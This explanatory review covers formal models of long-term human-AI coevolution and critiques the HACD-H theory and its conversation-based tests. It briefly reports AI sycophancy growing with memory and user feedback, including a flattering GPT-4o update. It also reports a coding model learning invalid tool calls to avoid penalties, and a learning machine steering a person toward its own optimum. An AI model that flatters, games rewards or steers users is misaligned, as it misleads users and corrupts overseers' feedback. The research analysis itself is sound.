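# Formal theories of social intelligence in long-term human-AI interaction and what they assume about feedback

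## What it means to model a person and an AI as one system

Human-AI coevolution is the mutual influence of people and AI systems over many interactions. For example, a person asks an assistant for advice and acts on some of it. The results shape the person's next request, which in turn shapes the assistant's reply. Formal models represent the person and the assistant as a single system. They include a few quantities for each, such as the person's trust and the assistant's readiness to agree, and specify how each quantity changes in response to the others. The long-run outcome can be calculated from these rules, and it can differ considerably from what a single conversation would suggest.

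*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) calls for a field of study devoted to this process, between AI research and complexity science. It builds its case on recommender systems, the programs that suggest posts, products or driving routes, where the feedback loop is easy to trace. Users' choices become training data, and the retrained recommender shapes their next choices, which become training data in turn. In 2017, for example, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways into the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. The travel times these apps use depend partly on routes the apps recommended.

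Later work went beyond recommenders. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) added language, delegation of decisions to machines, and regulation to the research agenda. *Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics* (Zhou, Luo and Chen, 2026) proposed that social intelligence emerges from the long-term relationship between a person and an AI.

### How each side changes

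When one person uses one assistant for several months, models track the person's beliefs, trust and skill, along with preference change, delegation and dependence. Preference change is a change in how the person evaluates the same outcome, rather than in what they know about it. Delegation is the share of tasks that the person hands to the AI. Dependence is a state in which the person does worse, or feels distress, without the AI. Someone can delegate many tasks without being dependent if they could take them back without doing worse or feeling distress.

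The assistant can change through its context, stored memory or retraining. Context is the text a language model receives as input each time it writes a reply, including the conversation so far. An assistant can therefore become warmer or more agreeable during a conversation even though its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, stay the same. Because this change comes from the context, it does not carry over to a new conversation.

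Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. At first it was a list of notes that ChatGPT wrote mainly when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and condenses them, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a rebuilt version, released in 2026, for use over several years. The process also revises old notes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. The remembered material is added to the context of later conversations, and the model's weights stay the same.

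Both routes change how assistants behave, often making them more sycophantic, meaning more likely to validate what the user says whether or not it is true. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each. Five language models then generated personal advice with and without that history. A memory profile built from the history raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the raw conversation raised agreement instead, by 25%, and GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Some of this effect is not adaptation to the person, since a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user raised agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout.

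Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, isolated the effect of personal information more cleanly by testing 14 language models with invented users and counting only unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right user directly before the question raised such agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of some other user made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate slightly. The effect of the right user's profile varied widely by model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

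Retraining changes the weights themselves. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, devised a way to do this from ordinary conversation, without ratings. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted yes or no only. The method shows the same language model the original question together with the complaint, and computes how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of the old answer has now become. The learning signal for a token is

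A = log [ p(token | conversation, user's next message) / p(token | conversation) ],

where each probability also takes into account the part of the answer that precedes the token. The signal is negative for tokens that the complaint makes less likely and positive for those it makes more likely, and training shifts the weights accordingly. The superfluous words lose ground and the bare "YES" gains. If the user simply changes the subject, the signal is close to zero and little happens.

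After training on 14,000 real conversations, the language model Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Adapting to a single user had a much larger effect. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the smaller Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the experimenters reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the learned behaviour reversed too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method does not by itself distinguish a benign user from one who is steering the model towards unsafe behaviour.

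Companies already retrain on users' reactions in live products. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, can ship a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, using rewards computed from users' responses to the previous version. This retraining pools many people's reactions, so each reaction changes the model only slightly for everyone, but the combined effect can be large. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably amplified this behavior.

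### States and where they lead

A state variable is a quantity that a model tracks over time, such as skill, trust or belief. An update rule gives its next value based on the current values of all the state variables and any outside inputs. Applying the rules repeatedly produces a path, or trajectory. An equilibrium is a state that the update rules leave unchanged. An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories move towards, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it.

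Not every equilibrium is an attractor, as a made-up rule shows. Let x be a person's trust in an assistant, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let

x(next) = 3x² − 2x³.

Trust levels of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all equilibria because the update leaves them unchanged. From 0.45, trust falls to 0.43, then to 0.39, and is below 0.1 by the sixth step, while from 0.55 it rises above 0.9 in the same number of steps. Only 0 and 1 attract nearby values, and 0.5 is the border between their basins. Two people who start with almost the same trust, but on either side of 0.5, therefore end up at opposite extremes.

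The time scale of a variable is how long it takes to change noticeably. An assistant's context changes in seconds and its weights over hours or months. A person's skill presumably takes weeks or longer to erode. When two time scales are very different, modellers often hold the slow variable fixed, work out where the fast one settles, and then let the slow one change.

### A loop in two equations

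The simplest model of mutual influence has one state variable on each side. Let h be the strength of a person's conviction on some matter, and m the strength with which the assistant's replies support it, both in arbitrary units:

h(next) = 1 + a·m

m(next) = b·h

The 1 stands for what the person draws from other sources. The number a measures how far the assistant's support moves the person, and b how far the assistant mirrors the person. At equilibrium the next values equal the present ones, so m = b·h. Putting this into the first equation gives h = 1 + ab·h, and therefore

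h = 1/(1 − ab).

The product ab is the loop gain, the factor by which a small change is multiplied on each trip round the loop. If h rises by one unit, the assistant's support rises by b, which raises h by a further ab. With a = b = 0.5, the gain is 0.25, so the further increases in h are a quarter of a unit, then a sixteenth, and so on. h settles at 1.33, not far above the 1 that the person would have reached alone. With a = b = 0.9, the gain is 0.81 and h settles at 5.26. A disturbance then takes about 22 trips to shrink to a hundredth of its size, compared with 4 at a gain of 0.25. Above a gain of 1, the change gets larger on every trip and h grows without limit.

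The resting value climbs very steeply as the gain nears 1. Raising both a and b from 0.5 to 0.55 moves h only from 1.33 to 1.43, but raising them from 0.9 to 0.95 nearly doubles it, to 10.26. In a tightly coupled system, a small error in measuring either link can therefore make a forecast badly wrong. Nobody's conviction grows forever, so a realistic model has to replace these straight lines with curved rules that can limit the growth, like the one for trust. Such rules can also produce several attractors.

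Engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it counteracts one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) rightly focuses on whether a system converges, whatever the sign of its loop, but its claim that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems is too strong. The loop above is linear and positive, and it settles whenever the gain is below 1. Negative loops can also be unstable. If the person recoils from flattery, so that a is negative, and the gain is −1.2, each overshoot is larger than the last and in the opposite direction.

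A feedback loop is a chain of influence that returns to its start, here from the person to the AI and back to the person, so it needs both links. If a = 0, the person ignores the assistant, so h stays at 1 and m settles at b. If the assistant is instead fixed at m = 1 whatever the person does, then with a = 0.9 the person moves to 1.9 and stops there, well short of the 5.26 reached with both links in place. Both cases are one-way influence, because one party changes the other without being changed in return.

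Retraining a model creates a feedback loop only if earlier decisions affect the new data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lenders, who learn about repayment only from people they lent to. Their past decisions therefore determine whose repayment data they get. If the same data arrived whatever a lender decided, retraining would still change the lender's model, but that change would not be feedback from the lender's decisions.

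### Five questions to put to a model

Models that use the same vocabulary of loops and attractors can assume very different things. Five questions bring the differences out:

- Who adapts: the person, the AI or both?
- By what rule?
- How fast does each side change?
- What information comes in from outside the loop?
- Has anyone observed the loop itself, or only one of its links?

Co-adaptation means that each party adjusts to the other's adjustments, but much of the evidence does not show this. In the simulations by Kleine Buening and colleagues, users keep the same preferences until the experimenters change them, so only the AI adapts. Sometimes the makeup of a group of users changes even though no individual does. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognisers that work badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers may stop using them, which shifts the training data further towards native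 speakers.

Small details of an update rule can determine how a system's behavior develops. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting those calls as failures. A formal model that assumed only that "the AI learns from feedback" would not have captured the problem or the fix.

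Speed matters because a short study can end while a system is still improving. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, put small language models through simulated working lives of up to a year and retrained them every night on whichever of the day's attempts a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate program that looked for clear verdicts in users' reactions. It would have looked successful in a two-week trial, because for those two weeks it kept four of five lives near the level reached by training on true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to the level of language models that judged their own work.

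The same experiments show what happens when there is too little outside information. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it passed on were still failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), the feedback signal depends on the system's output and on an external information space, and the update depends on that signal. The constant 1 represents the external information in the two-equation example. Without it, h shrinks to zero when the gain is below 1, because the loop can only multiply what enters from outside.

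The hardest test to pass is usually whether anyone has observed the whole loop. Suppose a careful experiment with a frozen assistant establishes that a = 0.9. Conviction then settles at 1.82 if b is 0.5 and at 10 if b is 1, but never settles if b is 1.2. The experiment cannot show which will happen because it does not measure b. By contrast, Jain and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how a user's history changes the assistant, but not how the more agreeable replies then affected the user. Pedreschi and colleagues asked for data that record each round's recommendations, users' reactions and how the operator retrained the system on those reactions. Platforms own most such data and seldom release it. Researchers often do not even know how frequently a recommender is retrained, and Cursor's five hours is a rare published figure.

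## A theory in which social intelligence emerges from the relationship

Zhou and colleagues proposed the Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics Framework (HACD-H) in June 2026 to explain how a long relationship between a person and an AI system develops. HACD-H treats social intelligence as a property of the pair, which neither side has at the outset and which builds up as they interact. Psychologists usually treat it as an individual's ability, such as skill at reading other people's intentions and feelings. If HACD-H is right, a more powerful language model will not automatically make a better long-term partner, because part of what matters develops only during the relationship.

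The idea is plausible, since two people who have worked together for years often need only a few words where strangers would need a long discussion, and it would be odd to credit either of them alone. The mathematics and data behind HACD-H are much weaker than the idea.

### The state and its update rule

HACD-H has four state variables. E stands for emotion, and R for the relationship, which covers trust, intimacy, familiarity and engagement. M is social memory, meaning what remains of earlier exchanges, and P is the consistency of personality. Together they form the state X = (E, R, M, P), which changes according to

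X(next) = F(X, U),

where U is the input from the interaction at that moment and F is the update rule.

Zhou and colleagues do not specify F, and almost any process fits the equation if F can be anything. A thermostat, for example, also has a state, an input and a next state. The made-up trust rule in the previous section at least implies that trust just below 0.5 will fall, which a measurement could disprove. Without F, nobody can calculate where a relationship will settle, how long it will take or whether there is more than one possible outcome.

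HACD-H also has no separate variables for the person and the AI, so it is unclear whose emotion, memory and personality the four letters describe. If R is the average of the person's trust in the assistant and the assistant's warmth towards the person, an R of 0.5 could mean a trusting person (0.9) with a cold assistant (0.1), or a wary person (0.1) with a warm assistant (0.9). These two relationships would presumably develop differently, even though they have the same R.

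Without separate variables for the person and the AI, the equations can't represent the influence of either on the other, so they contain no feedback loop and no loop gain. Zhou and colleagues describe a loop in words, in which trust and intimacy lead to more supportive conversation, which leads to more trust. But that description would fit just as well if the influence ran only one way, with a person gradually warming to an assistant that never changes.

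Models of married couples show how to avoid the problem. Cook, Tyson and colleagues, in *Mathematics of marital conflict*, give each spouse a set point (the mood he or she would settle into without the other's influence), an emotional inertia and an influence function, which describes how one spouse's mood affects the other's. For a person with state h and an assistant with state m, equations of this kind would be

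h(next) = c₁ + r₁·h + f(m)

m(next) = c₂ + r₂·m + g(h).

The inertias r₁ and r₂, together with c₁ and c₂, determine the set points. The functions f and g describe how the person and the assistant influence each other. If g is flat, the assistant does not respond to the person and there is no feedback loop. Researchers could check this by estimating f and g separately, whereas HACD-H has no equivalent of either function.

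### Eight propositions without proofs

The eight propositions that Zhou and colleagues call theorems are better read as hypotheses. A theorem has to be derived from explicit assumptions, but they give no derivations, and because they leave F unspecified, there is little to derive the propositions from.

| No. | Subject | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time scales | Emotion changes fastest, then relationship, then memory, then personality |
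| 2 | Attractors | A long enough interaction settles into a stable pattern |
| 3 | Trust basins | Stable relationships move to regions where the slope of a "trust potential" is zero |
| 4 | Phase transitions | Social intelligence changes much faster in some critical region |
| 5 | Energy landscape | States differ in energy, and the low points are stable relationships |
| 6 | Emergence | Social intelligence is a function of E, R, M and P |
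| 7 | Energy and intelligence | In stable relationships, higher social intelligence goes with lower energy |
| 8 | Optimisation | Energy falls as the relationship goes on |

Some of these propositions could hardly be false. Proposition 6 is only that social intelligence depends in some way on the four variables. It would be true even if the function just returned R, in which case "social intelligence" would be another name for the relationship and nothing would have emerged. Proposition 4 needs a definition of "much faster", because any curve that isn't straight is steeper in some places than in others. Physicists use "phase transition" for changes like water freezing, where a small drop in temperature turns a liquid into a solid. A growth curve with a steep middle doesn't show a comparable change.

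Proposition 3 has a different defect. A zero slope is not enough to make a state stable, because the slope of a surface is zero at the top of a hill as well as at the bottom of a valley.

Propositions 2 and 8 contradict each other as written. A relationship at equilibrium has constant energy, but under proposition 8, energy always falls. Rewording proposition 8 to "energy never rises" would fix this case, but not the case of a couple who cycle between quarrels and reconciliations. That cycle is also an attractor, and their energy would have to fall at each step yet return to its original value after a full cycle.

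### An energy landscape without valleys

Energy is the quantity that is supposed to tie the theory together. It measures how unstable and uncertain a relationship is and how much effort it takes to keep going. Zhou and colleagues define it as a weighted sum,

energy = αE + βR + γM + δP,

with all four weights positive. They picture the possible states as a landscape in which height is energy. Relationships roll downhill into valleys, and the valleys are stable relationships with trust and attachment.

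This formula cannot produce such a landscape because its slope is the same everywhere. If R rises by 0.1, energy rises by 0.1β, whatever the values of R and the other variables. The landscape therefore has no valleys, and its lowest point is at a corner. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, that corner is where all four are zero. Taken literally, the formula implies that the most stable state has no emotion, no relationship, no memory and no consistent personality.

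It also has the wrong sign for trust. Trust is part of R and β is positive, so energy rises with trust, but the text associates trust with low energy. Zhou and colleagues may have reversed the scale of R, so that a high value means a weak relationship, but they do not say so. Even so, reversing a scale would only move the lowest point to a different corner.

For comparison, Abplanalp, Maimone and Green (2025), in *Viewing social isolation as a complex dynamical system*, write down a landscape that really can have two valleys. Their single variable Z stands for how socially connected a person is, and the height of the landscape is

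V = Z⁴/4 − aZ²/2 − bZ.

With a = 1 and b = 0, the landscape has a valley at Z = −1, which represents isolation, another at Z = 1, which represents connection, and a ridge between them at 0. Apart from random disturbances, a person's Z changes at a rate equal to the downhill slope, −Z³ + aZ + b. Someone at 0.5 therefore drifts towards connection and someone at −0.5 towards isolation. Changing b tilts the landscape. When b rises above about 0.385, with a still at 1, the isolated valley disappears and everyone drifts towards connection.

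*Quantifying the stability landscapes of psychological networks* (Cui, Lunansky and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same downhill rule. Applied to the energy formula of HACD-H, this rule would make R fall at the constant rate β until it could fall no further, so trust would decline at the same speed in every relationship. That is implausible, and Zhou and colleagues do not believe it, but they give no other rule that connects the landscape to how relationships change.

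The formula might produce valleys if E, R, M and P were curved functions of something more basic. For example, if emotional turmoil were greatest at middling levels of trust, a graph of energy against trust might have a valley at each end. But the valleys would come entirely from the curved functions, and HACD-H includes no such functions.

### The conversations used to test it

Zhou and colleagues tested their propositions on conversations from DuLeMon, a Chinese dataset of 27,501 dialogues. Xu, Gou and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory* to train chatbots to remember what users tell them about themselves. Paid online crowd-workers wrote the dialogues in random pairs, with one playing the chatbot and the other the user. Each was given a persona consisting of a few invented facts, such as being a painter. Because no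 AI system took part, neither "trust in the AI" nor the AI's adaptation to its user could occur in these conversations.

There are no long relationships in the dialogues either. In 3,001 of them, the person playing the chatbot could see a few facts about the user, as though the two had talked before, though they had not. In the other 24,500, that person knew only the chatbot's own persona. Each dialogue ended after about 16 utterances on average. Xu and colleagues considered it an advantage that their method did not need repeated sessions, which are expensive to collect. That made sense for training a chatbot's memory, but a theory of long-term interaction needs data from repeated sessions.

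The workers' instructions required the "user" to cooperate with the conversation, the "chatbot" to keep it going, and both to make it natural, smooth and not embarrassing. Dialogues could open with greetings and self-introductions. Text written to these instructions will probably look friendlier and more intimate towards the end, even if the writers felt no closer to each other.

Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 2,400 dialogues from this material, with a total of about 14,700 turns, or roughly six per dialogue. Xu and colleagues required at least eight utterances from each speaker, so the sample should contain at least 19,200 turns even if an utterance and its reply count as one. Some of the text must have been lost, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain how. HACD-H's test therefore treats part of a single chat as a long-term trajectory.

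The measurements came from software. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a program that converts text into numbers inferred trust, intimacy, engagement and warmth from the wording. Another program estimated personality using the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types. The emotion scores come from a tool that Zhou, Luo and Chen described in *Expansion Quantization Network* (2024). It learns from texts that people have labelled with emotions, where each emotion marked counts as 10 and every other emotion as 0. The trained tool then gives new texts values in between, which Zhou, Luo and Chen interpret as the strength of the emotion. But the people who labelled the texts marked only which emotions were present, so a score of 4 for sadness may just mean that the wording somewhat resembles text labelled sad.

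Automatic labels can be useful if someone checks them against the participants' own reports, but nobody asked these crowd-workers how they felt about their partners. It is also unclear what the correct answer would be for someone paid to play a chatbot.

### What the measurements showed

The result for time scales contradicts part of the theory. Zhou and colleagues gave each group of variables a stability score based on how little it changes from one turn to the next. Emotion scored 0.866, memory 0.946, personality 0.983 and relationship 1.000. Proposition 1 requires the order emotion, relationship, memory, personality, from least to most stable, but relationship was the most stable group. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, and a random ordering would get three right on average. Zhou and colleagues still present the scores as evidence for their hierarchy and do not discuss why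 relationship is out of place.

The relationship score of 1.000 is strange, and the paper does not give the formula behind it. If the score is 1 minus the average change, trust and intimacy stayed practically constant, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in trust reported from the same dialogues. If the scores were scaled so that the highest is 1, a score of 1.000 shows only that relationship ranked first.

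Step size also doesn't measure time scale. A mood that alternates between 0.50 and 0.51 at every turn takes tiny steps but has no lasting trend. Trust that climbs by 0.05 at every turn takes bigger steps and keeps rising throughout the conversation. A score based on step size would rank the mood as more persistent than the trust.

Zhou and colleagues plotted all the turns by trust and intimacy, and took the two regions where the turns clustered to be attractors. But a cluster on such a plot shows where conversations are, not whether they are moving towards it. Cui and colleagues do calculate landscapes from how often states occur, by setting the height of a state to −ln P, where P is the probability of finding the system in that state. However, their P is the long-run probability, after the distribution has stopped changing, and dialogues of some 16 utterances are too short to reach that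 point. The two clusters could instead be two kinds of dialogue. A random sample of 2,400 dialogues would include about 260 in which the "chatbot" already knew something about the user, and these might look more intimate throughout without moving towards an attractor.

Two stable states can be hard to find even in much better data. Cui and colleagues calculated a landscape for depression from the symptoms of 8,973 twins. It had one valley, at no symptoms, and only a flat stretch around six symptoms, where a second valley might have been expected. They caution that a landscape calculated from a group supports conclusions about the group but generally not about any individual in it.

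The most prominent result is a negative correlation between energy and social intelligence (r = −0.391), which means that one accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. The reported p < 0.001 adds little, since with 14,700 independent turns even a correlation of 0.03 would reach that level.

More importantly, energy and the index of social intelligence share variables. Zhou and colleagues built the index from trust, engagement, growth in attachment and growth in emotional dependency. Trust and engagement are also part of R, which is part of energy. Suppose energy and the index are each the sum of four unrelated, equally variable numbers. If one number appears in both sums with opposite signs, the correlation is −0.25, and if two do, it is −0.5. The reported value lies between these, so overlap alone could produce a correlation of about this size. Whether it did depends on the weights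 and on whether R was reversed, and the paper gives neither. If R was not reversed, the overlap would push the correlation upwards, and the negative result would have to come from the other three terms. The labelled data are public, so other researchers could recalculate the correlation without the shared variables.

For proposition 8, Zhou and colleagues report that energy fell over the course of a dialogue with a mean slope of −0.0684. They do not give the range of the energy values, so it is hard to tell whether the decline is large or trivial. The memory part of the energy includes a decay score. If that score depends on the number of turns so far, energy will drift in every conversation, including a hostile one. Comparing this slope with the slope in artificial dialogues, made by combining turns from unrelated conversations, would show how much of the decline is related to a developing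 relationship.

### When dependence counts as intelligence

One component of the index, growth in emotional dependency, deserves more attention than the statistics. The pair becomes more socially intelligent by definition as this quantity grows, although a label inferred from text may capture something milder than actual dependence, such as expressions of need.

Two people might trust their assistants equally and talk to them equally often. After a few difficult months, one might be seeing friends again while the other can no longer fall asleep without talking to the assistant. The index would give the second relationship the higher score because it counts dependency growth as a positive. If its four components have equal weight, a 0.4 rise in dependency growth would cancel out a 0.4 fall in trust.

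Others treat the same quantity as a danger. OpenAI has added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety testing for new models, checking whether replies break its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT (*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*). Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that China has introduced rules for AI services that simulate human personality in sustained emotional interaction. The rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the increasingly prominent risks of such services.

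Dependence is at most a side effect of a good relationship, and it can also result from a bad one. People in happy marriages depend on each other, and nobody takes this as a sign that they lack social intelligence. Attachment to an assistant may likewise be a by-product of feeling understood. But if an index adds dependence to the total, its score doesn't show which kind of relationship produced it.

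Zhou and colleagues suggest that future AI systems could aim to keep relationships in stable, low-energy regions. If developers followed this advice, the problem would become practical, because a stable state can be bad for the person in it. In the model of Abplanalp and colleagues, isolation can be a deep valley, and a person in it slides back after every disturbance, even a pleasant one such as making a new acquaintance. Rewarding an AI companion for stability would not encourage it to help that person out of isolation.

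User satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of success, because the relationship shapes both what people want from an AI and how they judge whether they are getting it (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*). A user who has become dependent on the assistant may sincerely give it the highest rating, so the standard of success has to come at least partly from outside the relationship.

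Performance on tasks is one such standard. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people with a statistical model that separates the ability to solve problems alone from the ability to solve them with an AI, adjusting for task difficulty. The two abilities were distinct. People who were better at working out other people's perspectives did better with the AI, but not on their own. This measure keeps the most interesting part of HACD-H, an intelligence that appears only in the partnership, without giving credit for attachment. Testing whether that intelligence grows with the relationship would require measuring the same pairs repeatedly.

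### What a real test would need

The nested time scales in HACD-H are a useful idea. Moods can change within a conversation, whereas trust may take weeks to build and personality changes little in a year. Because these time scales are so far apart, a modeller could treat emotion as already settled and follow only the slower variables. Proposition 1 also states the idea in a form that data can contradict, and the score for relationship did contradict it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one collection of conversations, that programs inferred many of the variables, and that they studied only pairs. They leave to future work whether an intervention can change the attractors. They do not list among the limitations that no AI took part in the conversations.

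A proper test would follow people who use a real assistant over many months. Researchers have already run month-long trials with real AI partners. The test would measure the person and the assistant separately. The person can answer questions about trust and mood, while the researchers record the assistant's version and stored memory. They could also give every user's assistant the same test questions each month to see how far each has drifted from its starting point.

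Estimating the parameters of the two-valley model takes far more data than six turns per dialogue provide. Abplanalp and colleagues generated artificial data from the model and checked whether they could recover the values of a and b they had used. With 90 observations per person, three a day for a month, the typical error was 0.45 for a and 0.46 for b. With 1,825 observations, five a day for a year, the errors fell to 0.20 and 0.24. This is a marked improvement, as they say, but the true values of a lay between 1.0 and 1.6 and those of b between −0.25 and 0.25, so guessing the middle of each range every time would have given smaller errors, about 0.17 and 0.14. Even when the model is known to be correct, then, a year of intensive questioning would not reliably distinguish one person's landscape from another's within these ranges.

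Since few people will answer five questionnaires a day for a year, Abplanalp and colleagues suggest measuring occasionally over a long period, with short bursts of frequent measurement. This suits HACD-H well because the bursts can capture emotion and the occasional measurements can capture trust. Pooling data from many people would also help, but it would require assuming that their landscapes have something in common.

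Observation alone would not establish the direction of influence, so researchers would have to intervene. They could switch off the assistant's memory for a random half of the participants. If those relationships develop just as well, adaptation through memory does not drive them. Researchers could also interrupt the service for a week. A relationship in a basin of attraction should return to its earlier state afterwards, and the interruption would show directly which participants had become dependent on the assistant.

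Such a study would also have to separate emergence from ordinary engineering. Xu and colleagues added a memory to a chatbot and let it talk to a simulated user over four sessions. Human judges rated how consistent its replies were with what the two had revealed about themselves, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average rose from 0.40 to 0.87. The designers had built that ability in, so no theory of emergence is needed to explain it. A better test would swap partners. After six months, some people would continue with their own assistant, and others would get one that had spent that time with somebody else. A third group would get a new assistant with a written summary of everything their old one had stored about them. If social intelligence belongs to the pair, the original pairs should do better on shared tasks than both other groups. If the summary works just as well, the apparent emergent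 property was information about the user, which can be copied.

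## A game in which a person and a learning machine adapt to each other

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) supplied the separate variables and update rules that HACD-H lacks, but for a far simpler relationship, in which a person moves a cursor and an algorithm reacts. They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to predict where each person and algorithm should settle, then compared the predictions with what people did. *Scientific Reports* published the journal version under the same title in August 2025 (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025).

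The participant chose a number h between −1 and 1 by moving the cursor left or right, while the machine chose a number m. Here h and m are actions, not the conviction and support of the earlier two-equation example. Each side had a cost to keep as low as possible:

person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

Both costs depend on both actions, so neither side fully controls its own cost. The person's cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, while the machine's is zero at h = 0 and m = 0, so their interests partly conflict.

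Participants saw a bar whose height showed their current cost, and the experimenters told them to keep it as small as possible. The screen did not show the formulas or the machine's action or cost. Participants joined online for a session of 10 to 14 minutes, and each took part in only one of three experiments. The experiments differed only in the machine's learning rule.

### Four places where play can settle

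At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own action. For a fixed h, the machine's cost is lowest where its slope, m − h, is zero, so the machine's best reply is m = h. For a fixed m, the slope of the person's cost is h − m/3 + 2/15, so the person's best reply is h = m/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2. If each side keeps replying to the other's last action, the resulting feedback loop has a gain of 1/3 and settles at this point.

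People often reach Nash equilibria with each other, too. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. Most play ended at Nash solutions, but when one person played both sides, one with each hand, the solutions were cooperative.

At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads by anticipating how the other will reply. Suppose the person leads and the machine always replies with m = h. Replacing m with h in the person's cost gives

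2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125,

which is lowest at h = 0.2. The person's cost there is 0.08, compared with 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium.

A third possibility is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each side acts optimally given its conjecture about how far the other would move in response to a change, and both conjectures are correct. In this game, the machine moves 1.35 units for each unit the person moves, and the person moves 0.54 units in the opposite direction for each unit the machine moves.

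Finally, the machine can lead by committing to a rule for its replies, m = L·h, where it chooses the slope L. The person's cost then contains the term (2/15 − 22L/75)·h, which disappears when L = 5/11. The remaining cost, about 0.4h² + 0.096, is lowest at h = 0. The rule then gives m = 0, which makes the machine's cost zero. The person therefore reaches the machine's optimum by minimising their own cost, an outcome that game theorists call a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

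| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The person is worse off at the machine's optimum than when they lead, but better off than at the Nash equilibrium, so whether steering has harmed someone depends on what would have happened otherwise.

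### Experiment 1: how fast the machine learns

In the first experiment, with 20 participants, the machine used gradient descent, which means taking small steps downhill on its own cost while treating the person's action as fixed. For this cost, the rule is

m(next) = m + α(h − m),

so the machine closes a fraction α of the gap between its action and the person's, 60 times a second. At α = 0.003 it takes about four seconds to close half the gap, and at α = 0.3 about a thirtieth of a second. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven speeds, from α = 0, where m stayed at −0.2, to α = 1, where the machine copied the person at every step. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each speed, in random order.

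Play shifted from the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed to the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. At these two speeds, the average human action did not differ significantly from the predicted value.

For example, suppose both actions are at −0.2 and the person nudges the cursor to −0.1. If the machine stays where it is, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, so the bar grows and the person goes back. If the machine follows at once, the cost falls to 0.116, so the bar shrinks and the person continues to the right. The person therefore learns opposite lessons from the same movement and the same cost formula, depending on whether the machine follows at once.

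This explanation depends on how people learn. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if the person also used gradient descent, treating m as fixed at each instant, the machine's speed would not change where the pair could settle. But people appear to try a movement and watch what happens to the bar, so what they learn includes the machine's reaction. A simulated person who learned this way, more slowly than the machine, reproduced the shift.

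*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same shift in games where the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers, with 30 participants in each version. The results also show how a machine could steer someone without a model of that person. The researchers had placed the machine's optimum halfway between the two equilibria. When the machine learned at a middling speed, play settled near that optimum and the machine's cost was close to zero. A developer who tried several learning speeds and kept the one with the lowest machine cost would have chosen that speed.

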